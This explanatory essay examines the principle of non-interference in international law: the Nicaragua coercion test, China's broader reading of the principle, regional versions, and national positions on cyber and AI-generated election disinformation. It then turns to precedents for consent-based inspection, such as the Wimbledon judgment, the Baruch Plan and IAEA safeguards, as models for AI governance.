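# The Principle of Non-Interference in International Technology and AI Governance

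## What does non-interference mean and where does it come from?

Non-interference is the principle that states should stay out of one another's internal affairs. Governments use the term in two senses. In the narrower sense, it is a rule of international law that a state may not coerce another state on a matter the other is free to decide for itself. In the broader sense, it is a diplomatic stance that lets a government object to foreign criticism, sanctions or lobbying without having to show that anyone broke the law. International lawyers writing in English mostly call the legal rule "non-intervention" and use "interference" for conduct that may be merely unwelcome, though many official documents mix the two words.

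The core of the legal rule is fairly settled. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled on United States support for armed rebels in Nicaragua and set two conditions for prohibited intervention that most lawyers still start from. The intervention must concern a matter that sovereignty leaves each state to decide, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy, and the intervening state must use coercion. Lawyers disagree about where coercion begins, but criticism falls short of it. *Intervention, Prohibition of* (Kunig, 2008), an entry in a standard encyclopedia of international law, holds that states may criticise one another's internal politics if they have facts to support the criticism.

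As a diplomatic stance, non-interference covers much more than the legal rule against coercion. In February 2022 Britain announced a wider visa scheme for some residents of Hong Kong, and China's embassy in London replied that the policy "grossly interferes in Hong Kong affairs" and seriously breached international law. A British decision about whom to let into Britain is hard to describe as coercion. Even so, the legal scholars Seppänen and Smith (2025), in *The New Chinese Doctrine of Non-Intervention*, warn against treating such statements as mere posturing. They think China is advancing a rival account of the law, in which whether interference is unlawful depends on who is interfering with whom, in what setting and for what purpose. They take the colonial history behind that account seriously but find the account hard to reconcile with existing rules, because a ban broad enough to cover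 criticism would also cover much ordinary diplomacy.

### Ganshe and ganyu

Translation makes the two senses harder to keep apart. Chinese has two common words for meddling, *ganshe* (干涉) and *ganyu* (干预), and neither corresponds to a single English word. Seppänen and Smith show that the translators of the UN's 1970 declaration on friendly relations always turned "intervention" into *ganshe*, but turned "interference" into *ganshe* in some places and *ganyu* in others. Some scholars consider *ganshe* the more forcible word, yet UN translators have used *ganyu* for "humanitarian intervention" by military means.

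China and Russia used both *ganshe* and *ganyu* in a 2016 joint declaration on international law. They endorsed the principle of *bu ganshe* ("no *ganshe*") and, in the same sentence, condemned any *ganyu* aimed at changing a legitimate government as a violation of it. The best-known Chinese statement of the principle is the third of the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence. Its Chinese wording, given in the China Media Project's *five principles of peaceful coexistence*, uses the verb *ganshe*, but official English versions use "non-interference". An English-speaking lawyer therefore reads the looser of the two English terms, while a Chinese reader sees the word that UN translators chose for the legal rule.

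Better dictionary definitions would not settle the question, because the Chinese foreign ministry often explicitly calls the interference it complains about illegal. Vagueness can also be useful. Seppänen and Smith cite the Shanghai scholar Zheng Chen, who argues that the blurred boundary "creates space for diplomatic flexibility", since nobody has defined in advance which acts count as interference.

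### Sovereignty and the UN Charter

Both senses rest on sovereignty, a state's supreme authority within its territory and its independence from other states. Under Article 2(1) of the UN Charter, the organisation is based on the "sovereign equality" of its members. A small island state therefore has the same legal rights as the United States, even if it can do less with them.

Article 2(7) of the UN Charter is the provision that governments quote most often. It bars the UN from intervening in "matters which are essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", meaning matters that international law leaves a state free to decide. Governments often cite the article against each other, but its wording covers only the UN. Kunig therefore applies it only to UN organs and finds the rule between states in Article 2(1), reasoning that sovereignty would be incomplete if everyone else had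 no duty to respect it. The Congolese jurist Ivon Mingashang takes a wider view in *The principle of non-intervention in international law*, a 2025 proposal to the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law. Mingashang argues that a prohibition on the UN must apply all the more to its individual members.

The drafting history supports Kunig's reading. Kunig interprets "intervene" in Article 2(7) so broadly that even a non-binding UN recommendation can breach it, whereas one state unlawfully intervenes in another's affairs only through coercion. A government that invokes Article 2(7) against another state's criticism is therefore relying on a rule for the UN that is stricter than the one that applies between states.

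The article ends with an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII of the Charter, which domestic jurisdiction does not bar. The Security Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade or communications, and may authorise military action if it judges those inadequate. All UN members have agreed in advance to carry out its decisions. Each such decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it, so the exception is of little use against those five or the states they protect.

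What counts as domestic also changes over time. Kunig defines domestic affairs as whatever treaties, custom and other international rules do not regulate, an area that has shrunk as states have made rules on human rights, minorities and migration. A government that signs a treaty on a subject can no longer tell the other parties that the subject is purely domestic. Nobody has drawn up a general list of what remains. Seppänen and Smith contrast this with the European Union, whose treaties at least try to divide powers between the Union and its members.

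### From Latin America to Bandung

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel declared non-intervention a legal principle in 1758. Revolutionary France wrote it into a constitutional decree in 1790, but two years later promised to help every people that wished to recover its liberty. European powers mostly chose intervention in the nineteenth century. Austria intervened in Naples in 1821 and France in Spain in 1823, both to put down revolutionary governments.

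Pressure for a real rule came from Latin America, where the United States claimed a right to intervene to protect its citizens and interests and to collect debts. In 1854 an American warship bombarded and destroyed a town in Nicaragua, partly to avenge an insult to the US minister there and partly to press an American company's claims. Treaties with Cuba and Panama in 1903 gave the United States an express right to intervene in both countries. The American republics responded with the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), adopted at the International Conference of American States and ratified by the United States. Under Article 8, no state has "the right to intervene in the internal or external ...". Under Article 4, a state's rights follow from its existence and do not depend on its power to enforce them. According to the historian Arnulf Becker Lorca, whom Seppänen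 and Smith follow here, Article 8 created new law by prohibiting much that had been lawful. It does not limit the ban to coercive intervention. Western governments pressed for that limit later, to keep the rule narrow.

The principle's best-known form in Asia came from negotiations between China and India over Tibet. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China's Initiation of the Five Principles of Peaceful Co-Existence*, Britain had acquired special privileges in Tibet under treaties forced on the Qing dynasty, and independent India hoped to keep them. On 31 December 1953, Premier Zhou Enlai offered the Indian delegation five principles as a basis for the talks: respect for territory and sovereignty, non-aggression, non-interference, equality with mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. Indians generally credit the list to both Zhou and Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru,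 but an Indian interpreter at the talks later credited Zhou alone.

The *Agreement Between the People's Republic of China and the Republic of India* (1954) includes the list in its preamble. The rest of the agreement is practical, covering border markets, pilgrim routes and the papers that mule drivers had to carry. It lapsed after eight years, in 1962, and the two countries fought a war over their border that autumn.

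By then the principle had a much larger following. In April 1955, 29 governments met at Bandung in Indonesia for the Asian-African Conference (1955) and agreed on ten principles, among them "abstention from intervention or interference in the internal affairs of another country". They did not distinguish intervention from interference, and in a separate item they renounced "exerting pressures on other countries", which is much broader than any rule against coercion.

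The governments that endorsed non-interference at Bandung still thought some national policies should be open to outside comment or control. Respect for human rights came first on their list of principles. They urged France to accept self-determination in Algeria, which France treated as part of its own territory, and they condemned racial segregation in South Africa. They also wanted a ban on nuclear weapons under "effective international control", and they wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency to be created quickly, with proper Asian and African representation in its executive. A government that cites Bandung to oppose all international oversight of a dangerous technology has to ignore that part of the communiqué.

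### Why new states wanted the rule

Non-interference appealed to newly independent states because their former rulers still had money and troops, and a rule that applies equally to all states is worth most to those that cannot defend themselves by other means. China had never been wholly colonised, but it had similar reasons to value the principle. From the middle of the nineteenth century, foreign consuls exercised jurisdiction on Chinese soil, and foreign governments and companies dictated policy on matters including opium, railways and the telegraph. Chinese officials responded by coining terms such as "road sovereignty" and "police sovereignty" for the separate powers they meant to recover. Fear of the West motivated support for the principle at Bandung, but the legal scholar Antony Anghie, whom Seppänen and Smith cite, finds that some delegations supported non-intervention as protection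 against communist influence, including China's.

As former colonies joined the UN, they carried these concerns into the General Assembly. In 1965, the Assembly adopted the *Declaration on the Inadmissibility of Intervention in the Domestic Affairs of States* by 109 votes to none, with one abstention. The declaration singled out countries that had freed themselves from colonialism as especially exposed to intervention. It condemned armed intervention and ruled out economic and political measures meant to coerce another state into giving up its sovereign rights, but left the Security Council's powers intact. The Assembly repeated the rule against intervention in its 1970 *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation*.

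Declarations of this kind do not bind states by themselves, but the International Court of Justice drew on them in the Nicaragua case when it held that non-intervention belongs to customary international law, the unwritten law formed by the consistent practice of states that regard the practice as legally required. However, when the majority in the UN General Assembly tried to broaden the prohibition in the *Declaration on the Inadmissibility of Intervention and Interference in the Internal Affairs* (1981), many states opposed this, and Kunig gives the text no weight as a statement of general opinion.

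Lawyers still disagree on the rule's exact content. Mingashang complains that states conflate it with non-interference and use it to suit their interests. The International Law Commission has placed the subject on its long-term programme, a list of topics it may study (*Seventy-sixth Session (2025)*). In July 2026 it moved a different topic from that list into active work (International Law Commission, 2026).

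### Two regional versions

Regional organisations have adopted the principle on very different terms. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has one of the strictest versions. In its 2007 Charter, the members promise not to interfere in one another's internal affairs and to respect each member's right to live free of outside interference, subversion and coercion. They decide by consultation and consensus, and the Charter has no clause that allows the organisation to intervene when a government attacks its own people. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, the other members kept the junta's leader out of that October's summit but did not suspend Myanmar.

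The African Union's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act of 2000, uses similar language. Article 4(g), which Mingashang quotes, provides for "non-interference by any Member State in the internal affairs of another". But Article 4(h) allows the Union itself to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, if its assembly of heads of state so decides. The failure of African governments and the UN to stop the 1994 genocide in Rwanda strongly influenced the drafters. A member state still has no right to intervene alone, but each member accepts by joining that the Union as a whole may judge it in certain extreme cases.

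African leaders have been slow to use this power. In December 2015 the Union's Peace and Security Council authorised a force of 5,000 for Burundi. Burundi's government objected, and the following month the heads of state declined to send the force. Advance consent in a treaty gives outsiders standing to intervene, but they still need the political will to do so.

### Where AI comes in

In these debates, advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, also called frontier models. Developers train such a model by having computers process enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjust billions of numbers to improve the model's outputs. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model. Training compute is the total number of calculations used in training, measured in floating-point operations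 (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The largest training runs take more than 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and require data centres full of specialised chips.

Building an AI system appears to be a domestic matter. The data centre is on one state's territory, uses its power grid and is subject to its laws, and a government's choice of which industries to encourage is close to the core of what the Nicaragua judgment protects. But a thief can copy a model's weights across a border far more easily than anyone could move a reactor, and people abroad may suffer if someone uses a model for a cyberattack or its developers lose control of it. Governments have therefore begun to ask whether building such systems is an internal affair. China's AI diplomacy also treats AI as a possible instrument of interference. No treaty yet limits how capable a model a state may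 build, so by Kunig's test the matter remains largely domestic, as much of nuclear energy was until governments agreed to admit inspectors.

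## When does pressure on another state become unlawful?

States constantly put pressure on one another, and international law forbids only a small part of it. The test comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, which held that the United States had intervened unlawfully in Nicaragua in the early 1980s by arming and training the contras, rebels who were fighting the country's left-wing government. Under paragraph 205, an act is unlawful intervention only if it bears on a matter that each state may decide freely and is coercive. A government that persuades its neighbour to lower a tax meets the first condition but not the second.

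The Court said it would define only those aspects of the principle that mattered to the dispute. Arming rebels is coercive under any definition, so the judges did not have to decide how little pressure would be enough to count as coercion. American officials had sometimes justified intervention abroad by pointing to a country's ideology, armaments or foreign policy. The Court considered whether states had come to accept a general right to help a foreign opposition whose cause seemed worthy, and found that they had not. The United States had never claimed such a right in law and relied only on collective self-defence.

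### What counts as coercion

Seppänen and Smith compare three well-known attempts to define coercion and find them all inadequate. The 1992 edition of *Oppenheim's International Law*, a standard English treatise, describes wrongful intervention as interference that is "forcible or dictatorial or otherwise coercive" and in effect takes control of the matter away from the target state. Nobody has defined "dictatorial", and "forcible" adds little because the ban on the use of force already covers forcible acts.

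The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 expert study of how existing law applies to cyber operations, suggests defining coercion as "an affirmative act designed to deprive another State of its freedom of choice". The act must at least be capable of making the target do something it would otherwise not do, and the manual distinguishes it from persuasion, criticism and propaganda. Taken literally, this definition is too strict, because even a state under armed attack keeps some choice, if only whether to give in. A government with no choice at all would hardly be a state. Japan's power to dictate to Manchukuo, the regime it set up in north-east China in the 1930s, was evidence that Manchukuo was not sovereign.

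The UN's 1970 declaration on friendly relations is too broad about the aims of pressure. It forbids measures that coerce a state in order to subordinate its sovereign rights and to secure "advantages of any kind", a phrase that includes the advantages states seek in ordinary trade negotiations. A mere request cannot breach the declaration, because the measure must be coercive, but the text does not define coercion.

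Governments have had to take sides on what counts as coercion since they began to publish their views on cyber operations. *Disinformation Online and the Principle of Non-Intervention* (Czepulonis, 2025) separates two meanings of the term. Coercion as extortion means forcing another state to behave in a particular way, while coercion as control means depriving it of control over a decision. Both meanings appear in *Prohibition of intervention*, a collection of national positions from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre. Estonia, Norway and the Netherlands define coercion as making a state act against its will. Australia refers to depriving a state of the ability to control or decide sovereign matters. Britain said in 2022 that an operation might be coercive even if nobody could identify a specific act it had forced on the target.

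The threshold is also disputed. The African Union says in its 2024 common position that pressure need not completely remove a state's freedom of choice to be unlawful, and that a failed attempt is still unlawful. The United States calls the whole prohibition a relatively narrow rule.

### The baseline problem

Seppänen and Smith doubt that a better adjective would help, for a reason that comes from philosophy. In a 1969 essay, Robert Nozick tied coercion to a baseline. To coerce someone is, roughly, to threaten to make them worse off than they would otherwise be, or than they ought to be. In his example, an owner who regularly beats a slave says that obedience will spare the slave the next beating. The same statement is an offer when compared with the slave's ordinary day, because it improves their position, but a threat when compared with how anyone is entitled to live.

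Between states, too, it can be unclear whether one is threatening another or only withdrawing a favour. Suppose a government says it will stop sharing storm warnings with its neighbour unless the neighbour changes its media law. This is a threat if a treaty guarantees the warnings, but if they were a favour, the neighbour only stands to lose that favour. Even a generous loan might look coercive if its terms were good enough to overcome a government's will. Ukraine pleaded duress over a loan in a case that reached the UK Supreme Court in 2023.

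To judge whether pressure has taken away a freedom that a state ought to have, one must first know what that freedom is. Seppänen and Smith argue that the law can find this baseline only in the other half of the Nicaragua test, which concerns matters a state may decide freely. On their view, the two conditions reduce to the question of how much freedom international law owes a state in a given situation. They partly accept an older complaint that the definition of coercion is circular because lawyers call an act coercive when they already think it wrongful. They agree that coercion stands in for another idea, but say that idea is the freedom a state may expect.

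This argument is convincing about threats and offers but can mislead if taken further. A state's freedom covers certain subjects, and it also protects the state from certain kinds of influence over them. Each state decides its own tax policy, for example, but has no right to be free from foreign complaints about it. If lawfulness depended only on the subject, any foreign comment on a protected subject would be suspect. The law therefore also needs some account of which means of influence are acceptable, and the coercion requirement, though vague, leaves room for one.

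### What a state may decide for itself

The leading authority on the protected subjects is an advisory opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice. On 8 November 1921, the French government and the local rulers of two French protectorates, Tunis and part of Morocco, issued decrees on nationality. Melbourne Law School's *Advisory Opinion No. 4 (Nationality Decrees issued in Tunis and Morocco)* explains that the decrees made people born in a protectorate French nationals if a parent had also been born there and came under its French courts. Some were British subjects, and Britain protested. France refused arbitration, arguing that nationality was too closely bound up with a state's constitution. When Britain went to the Council of the League of Nations, France replied that the League's founding treaty barred the Council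 from recommending a settlement on matters "solely within the domestic jurisdiction" of one party. The Council asked the Permanent Court whether this dispute was such a matter.

The judges answered on 7 February 1923 that the extent of domestic jurisdiction is "an essentially relative question" that depends on how international relations develop. The law in principle left nationality to each state, but a state could limit its own discretion by agreement. Britain relied on its treaties with Morocco (1856) and Tunis (1875), which gave British subjects some exemption from local authority. France said the treaties had lapsed. The Court did not decide who was right. It held that the matter was no longer solely within France's domestic jurisdiction because nobody could resolve the dispute without interpreting international obligations.

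The Court required a provisional finding that a treaty was legally relevant before a government could rely on it to make a dispute international. The domestic-jurisdiction defence also failed only against states entitled to invoke the obligation, so the same policy can be a domestic matter in relation to one country and an international matter in relation to another. Kunig's observation that the domestic sphere shrinks as states make rules follows from this opinion, although each treaty shrinks that sphere only in relation to its parties. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1986, when the United States complained of Nicaragua's military build-up. It replied that the only rules limiting a state's armaments are those the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise.

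Applied mechanically, the 1923 formula would leave many states unprotected against foreign election-rigging, because they have joined human rights treaties that promise genuine elections and so subject elections to international regulation. It would be strange for a state to lose that protection by promising its own citizens a fair vote. Costa Rica's position in CCDCOE's collection avoids this result by protecting the choice of a political system regardless of the state's new international undertakings. The 1923 opinion can be read similarly, so that a treaty opens a subject to the other parties only as far as its promises go.

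### How China reads the test

The Chinese government interprets both conditions more broadly. As Seppänen and Smith reconstruct it, the government's argument starts from the Nicaragua judgment, under which the rule protects a state's choice of political system. On this argument, foreign criticism of a state's human rights record challenges that system and so may be an unlawful intervention. Chinese protests against such criticism usually do not explain how it is coercive.

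Under the unequal treaties of the nineteenth century, China had to open ports to foreign trade (Treaty of Nanjing, 1842) and cede territory (Convention of Peking, 1860). These were formally agreements between sovereign states, and the foreign powers relied on them as law. China still describes such treaties as unlawful because they were unequal. Someone who starts from that history will ask which side holds the power before asking what form the pressure takes.

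The practice of naming separate sovereignties, which began with roads and police, has continued. In 1994 Wang Huning, later the Chinese Communist Party's chief ideologist, wrote of "cultural sovereignty" as a defence against Western interference. When the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the imprisoned Chinese writer Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese government protested that the award interfered with its "judicial sovereignty".

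There is a serious case for the Chinese reading. The coercion requirement was a later, Western addition to the Montevideo rule, and the states that insisted on it were mostly the most influential ones. A rule that depends only on the form of pressure favours governments that can get their way quietly. China also has support from other states. In June 2022 Cuba, speaking for 69 states at the UN Human Rights Council, called Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Tibet China's internal affairs and objected to outsiders using human rights as an excuse to interfere there. Seppänen and Smith doubt that Western lawyers can dismiss Chinese statements as propaganda while treating their own governments' statements as evidence of law.

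The main objection comes from the American lawyer Tom Farer, who argued in 1985 that the UN declarations, read literally, "would outlaw diplomacy". Embassies exist largely to influence foreign governments. China's own conduct would violate the declarations on this reading. Its State Council Information Office publishes a yearly report on human rights violations in the United States, and in 2017 China joined a Security Council statement that called on Myanmar to stop using excessive military force in Rakhine State. A wide enough definition of internal affairs also protects the worst governments. In the 1990s China described the genocide in Rwanda and the ethnic cleansing in Srebrenica as domestic affairs.

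China also applies the doctrine unevenly. It has accepted World Trade Organization rulings on its censorship regime but rejected recommendations on censorship from the UN's periodic review of its human rights record. Seppänen and Smith acknowledge that the two processes dealt with different aspects of censorship and that only the trade rulings are binding. But non-binding recommendations exert less pressure than binding rulings, so under a rule about coercion China should object to them less. A doctrine that depends on who is interfering also conflicts with the modern law of state responsibility, under which an act is wrongful whoever commits it.

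Some Chinese lawyers want to narrow the principle of non-interference. Yang Zewei of Wuhan University has proposed a doctrine of "protective intervention" for humanitarian disasters and serious threats to China's interests abroad. Seppänen and Smith think this is one academic's idea, but that the party-state has approved the wider debate about loosening the principle.

### Western governments change their minds

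Western governments have meanwhile moved some way towards a position they used to reject. Willmer (2023), in *Does Digitalization Reshape the Principle of Non-Intervention?*, finds that they largely avoided mentioning the principle at the UN, where it had acquired an "authoritarian stain". In 1981 they voted together against a General Assembly declaration on the subject because they opposed a proposed "New International Information Order", which among other things treated spreading false or distorted news as unlawful. Cyberattacks and foreign meddling in elections made the principle attractive again, and some Western states now accept that a disinformation campaign can violate it. France's 2019 position includes a passage that China could adopt unchanged, which covers digital interference that "causes or may cause harm" to France's political, economic, social and cultural system and does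 not mention coercion.

The change has limits. Austria, Germany and Canada all say that open criticism remains lawful. They worry mostly about hidden or deceptive conduct, so their version of the rule still depends on the means a state uses, whereas China's depends largely on the subject and on who is speaking. Willmer also points out that nearly all the detailed statements had come from Western states, too narrow a group to change customary law. The African Union's common position has since made the debate less Western, and it includes a presumption that diplomatic discussions are not coercive.

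### The test applied to four acts

Suppose a foreign minister publicly condemns another state's new censorship law. The first condition probably holds, because how a state regulates its press is close to its choice of political system, unless a human rights treaty between the two states covers the point. The second condition fails because the minister has threatened nothing and the other state's parliament can ignore the speech. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice accepted that the United States could form its own view of human rights in Nicaragua and objected only to the use of force to improve them. Under Germany's position, even sharp criticism and persistent attempts to obtain a change through discussion are lawful. On the Chinese reading, the speech may well be unlawful, particularly if a powerful state makes it as part of a campaign against the political system.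 If the minister also threatened, for example, to end aid, the case would involve economic pressure, on which the law is much less clear.

A visa scheme for another state's residents is further from the core of the rule. The British scheme for Hong Kong residents to which China objected in 2022 changed Britain's own immigration rules and required nothing of the Chinese authorities. The 1923 opinion treated nationality as in principle each state's own affair, and the admission of foreigners looks similar. China can answer that the scheme interferes with its government of Hong Kong by giving residents a way to leave. China may be worse off than before the scheme, since it may lose skilled people. But under Nozick's baseline, this would be coercion only if China had a right to have Britain refuse them admission, and it is hard to see where such a right could come from except a British promise.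 If Britain had made one, the natural complaint would be breach of that promise rather than intervention.

Even Western governments disagree about whether covertly manipulating an election is unlawful. Suppose a foreign intelligence service uses AI to fabricate a recording of a candidate admitting to taking bribes, and spreads it through thousands of false local accounts two days before the vote. Elections are plainly a matter for each state, but it is less clear that this interference is coercive. Nobody has demanded anything, and the target government may not know that another state is involved, so the operation hardly resembles extortion. Voters still choose, and officials still count the votes correctly. If coercion means control, one can argue that the foreign service has taken over part of the decision by corrupting the information behind it, but much the same could be said of a slanted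 foreign broadcaster.

The national positions that CCDCOE had collected by mid-2024 do not specifically address AI-generated media, and they disagree about disinformation in general. Canada and the Czech Republic say the rule does not cover propaganda. Germany would consider scale and effect, and might find coercion if a campaign impeded the vote by setting off riots, kept significant groups from voting, or badly damaged trust in state institutions. Costa Rica reads the rule far more broadly, to include campaigns that mislead voters about the candidates. Norway allows merely persuasive activity but condemns the release of hacked documents to sway an election, even though such documents may be genuine. In the example closest to the fake recording, Austria says foreign disinformation about corruption would be unlawful if it caused a government to resign. This fits poorly with Austria's own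 definition, which requires one state to compel another to change its behaviour, unless the resignation counts as the compelled behaviour.

None of these definitions depends on how a falsehood was produced. AI makes convincing voices and faces cheap to produce, so a small team can reach the scale that Germany has in mind, but the content of the fake matters more to the legal result. If a cloned voice of an election official tells people in certain districts that polling day has moved, it deprives them of their votes. New Zealand's position treats a cyber operation that deprives a significant part of the electorate of the ability to vote as a likely violation, and Germany's position supports the same conclusion. A large campaign of that sort is therefore probably unlawful. The fabricated confession works by changing people's minds, and its legal status remains open. The same is true of the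 alleged Russian interference in the 2016 American election, which, as Willmer notes, targeted public debate rather than voting machinery.

Unlawful pressure is also hard to prove. Czechia and Romania require a causal link between the act and its effect, and Czepulonis concedes that the link between disinformation and harm is not always clear. Costa Rica and the African Union avoid part of this problem because they hold that an attempt can be enough. The victim must also show that a state was responsible. A wealthy individual or a company that floods a foreign election with fabricated videos does not break the rule unless a state directs or controls the work. In *From Non-Intervention to Positive Obligations*, Bayer (2025) asks whether international law, which mainly governs states, can deal with powerful private actors who interfere in foreign politics.

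Governments come closest to agreement about a cyber operation that alters the vote count. The United States called this a clear violation of the non-intervention rule in 2016, and Britain, Denmark, Australia, Israel and New Zealand have taken similar positions. Some governments would also call it a breach of sovereignty, though others deny that sovereignty is a separate rule. Like the fake recording, this operation does not fit the description of extortion, because the attackers make no demand and, if they succeed, the state swears in the wrong winner without noticing. It is coercive because the state has lost control of the result, which is a good reason to prefer the control definition.

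That definition also helps in judging AI-generated media, though it leaves the boundary unclear. Altering the count replaces the voters' decision, while deceiving voters with fake media leaves them to decide on bad information. A government that wants the law to treat both alike has to argue that states are entitled to an informed vote as well as a free one. Costa Rica's definition of coercion, depriving a state of the capacity for "free and informed choices", comes close to this. If that view prevails, governments that block foreign news in the name of accurate information will also be able to rely on it.

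## How have states accepted outside inspection without giving up sovereignty?

International inspectors regularly enter uranium plants, and lawyers do not count their visits as interference because the host state has agreed to them. A foreign official who entered the same plant without that consent would violate the state's sovereignty. The leading authority on such consent is the 1923 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice in the S.S. Wimbledon case.

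### The Wimbledon judgment

In March 1921 the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship chartered by a French company, reached the Kiel Canal in northern Germany with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany was neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia, whose final peace was not yet in force, and the canal's traffic director refused to let the ship through under Germany's neutrality orders. But Article 380 of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to ships of every nation at peace with it. Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued, and the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany in *Case of the S.S. Wimbledon* (1923).

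Germany had argued that a neutral state could not renounce in advance its right to turn away arms shipments, because that right was an essential part of its sovereignty. The Court agreed that a treaty restricts how a state uses its sovereign rights, but it refused to call this an abandonment of sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". A state that could not bind itself would have less sovereignty, because nobody could rely on its promises.

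The same reasoning applies to inspection. An inspector who enters under a treaty does not override the state's free choice, because the state chose to allow inspection when it joined the treaty. The subject of the inspection is also no longer purely domestic in relation to the other parties, as with nationality in the 1923 advisory opinion.

A state's consent to inspection extends only as far as the treaty does. The Court accepted that a limit on sovereignty should be read narrowly where the wording is unclear, but not so narrowly that the reading contradicts plain terms. Inspectors admitted to count uranium, for example, may not inspect a missile factory next door. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. Iraq had complained of spying for years, and on that point its complaint of interference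 was valid, regardless of what it was hiding.

### Consent under pressure

The Wimbledon case is an awkward example of free consent. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles after the Allies threatened to resume the war, and the Court applied Article 380 without asking how they had obtained the signature. The same reasoning would make China's unequal treaties valid. The judges also relied on the example of the Panama Canal, whose legal regime rested partly on the 1903 treaty that gave the United States its right to intervene in Panama.

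The law has since changed only in part. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if a state obtained it by a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter. Nineteen developing countries wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure as well. Western governments feared that this would put many treaties in doubt, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. A government that admits inspectors to save an aid package has therefore given valid consent, even if it did so reluctantly.

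Syria comes closer to the limit. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under international pressure, after a nerve agent attack that killed hundreds, as al-bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma* (2020) recounts. The pressure included an American threat of air strikes that the Security Council had not authorised. Syria could have argued under Article 52 that its accession was void. It did not, and would have gained little by doing so, because the Council separately ordered it to give up its chemical weapons two weeks later. But joining under pressure did not make Syria cooperative. al-bab describes it as never a particularly willing participant in a treaty that assumes those who sign will mostly comply.

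### The right to leave

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The article describes withdrawal as an exercise of national sovereignty. Sovereignty does not strictly require a right to withdraw, since the canal treaties in the Wimbledon case imposed restrictions meant to be permanent, but the NPT includes one. This right helps to show that the parties' consent is real, but it also makes inspection less dependable, because the main type of inspection agreement under the NPT lasts only as long as the state remains a party. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

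A state may not suspend inspections while it remains in the treaty, though it may leave. This rule is central to Iran's present dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections. The Agency stopped checking Iran's compliance when Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). The United States bombed three sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the Agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for safety reasons (IAEA, 2026). A year later it still could not account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the Agency's director general insisted that Iran could not suspend its inspection agreement "under any circumstances".

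Iranian politicians are now discussing lawful withdrawal from the NPT. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported that in November 2026 the head of a parliamentary committee said several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the authorities. *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, quotes another member of parliament who questions what the treaty is for after the attacks. The complaint has some force, because Iran had inspectors on its territory and was still bombed by two nuclear-armed states, one of which has never joined the treaty. But the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement the day before the first attack. In either case, Iran is legally required to give the IAEA access until a withdrawal takes effect.

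### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the first plan for international control of nuclear technology to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. The plan went far beyond inspection. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. It would also spread the peaceful benefits of atomic energy. Violators would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working.

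Baruch built on a State Department report from that spring, which expressed doubt that inspection alone could work. The report predicted that inspectors would constantly be pursuing national industries with strong reasons to hide things from them. But if the authority alone could lawfully run enrichment plants, any national plant would be a violation, and nobody would have to establish what its owners intended.

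The Soviet Union refused. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. Soviet delegates said that the authority's powers would violate national sovereignty and amount to interference in internal affairs, and they would not give up the veto. Their objection to the powers had some merit, because a body in which the Soviet Union expected to be outvoted would have decided where Soviet nuclear plants could be located. The commission endorsed the main American ideas in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet agreement the plan was never carried out.

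Six months later the Soviet Union offered its own plan, under which states would keep their nuclear facilities and an international commission would periodically inspect the declared ones and could investigate suspected breaches. Western governments thought this far too weak to uncover a hidden plant. The offer suggests that Moscow objected more to foreign ownership than to inspection. It is hard to say how much sovereignty mattered to Stalin, since Soviet scientists were already building the bomb they tested in August 1949, and he might have rejected any plan that stopped them. The Soviet Union also had a fair reason to refuse the American plan, because it would have had to open its mines and laboratories while the Americans still had their bombs.

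### Nuclear safeguards

The regime that most states eventually accepted looks more like the Soviet offer than the American one. States keep their nuclear industries, and the IAEA, founded in 1957, uses checks known as safeguards to verify that they do not divert material to weapons. A tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, explains that Article III of the NPT obliges every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The state declares its material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements and use cameras and seals to detect tampering between visits.

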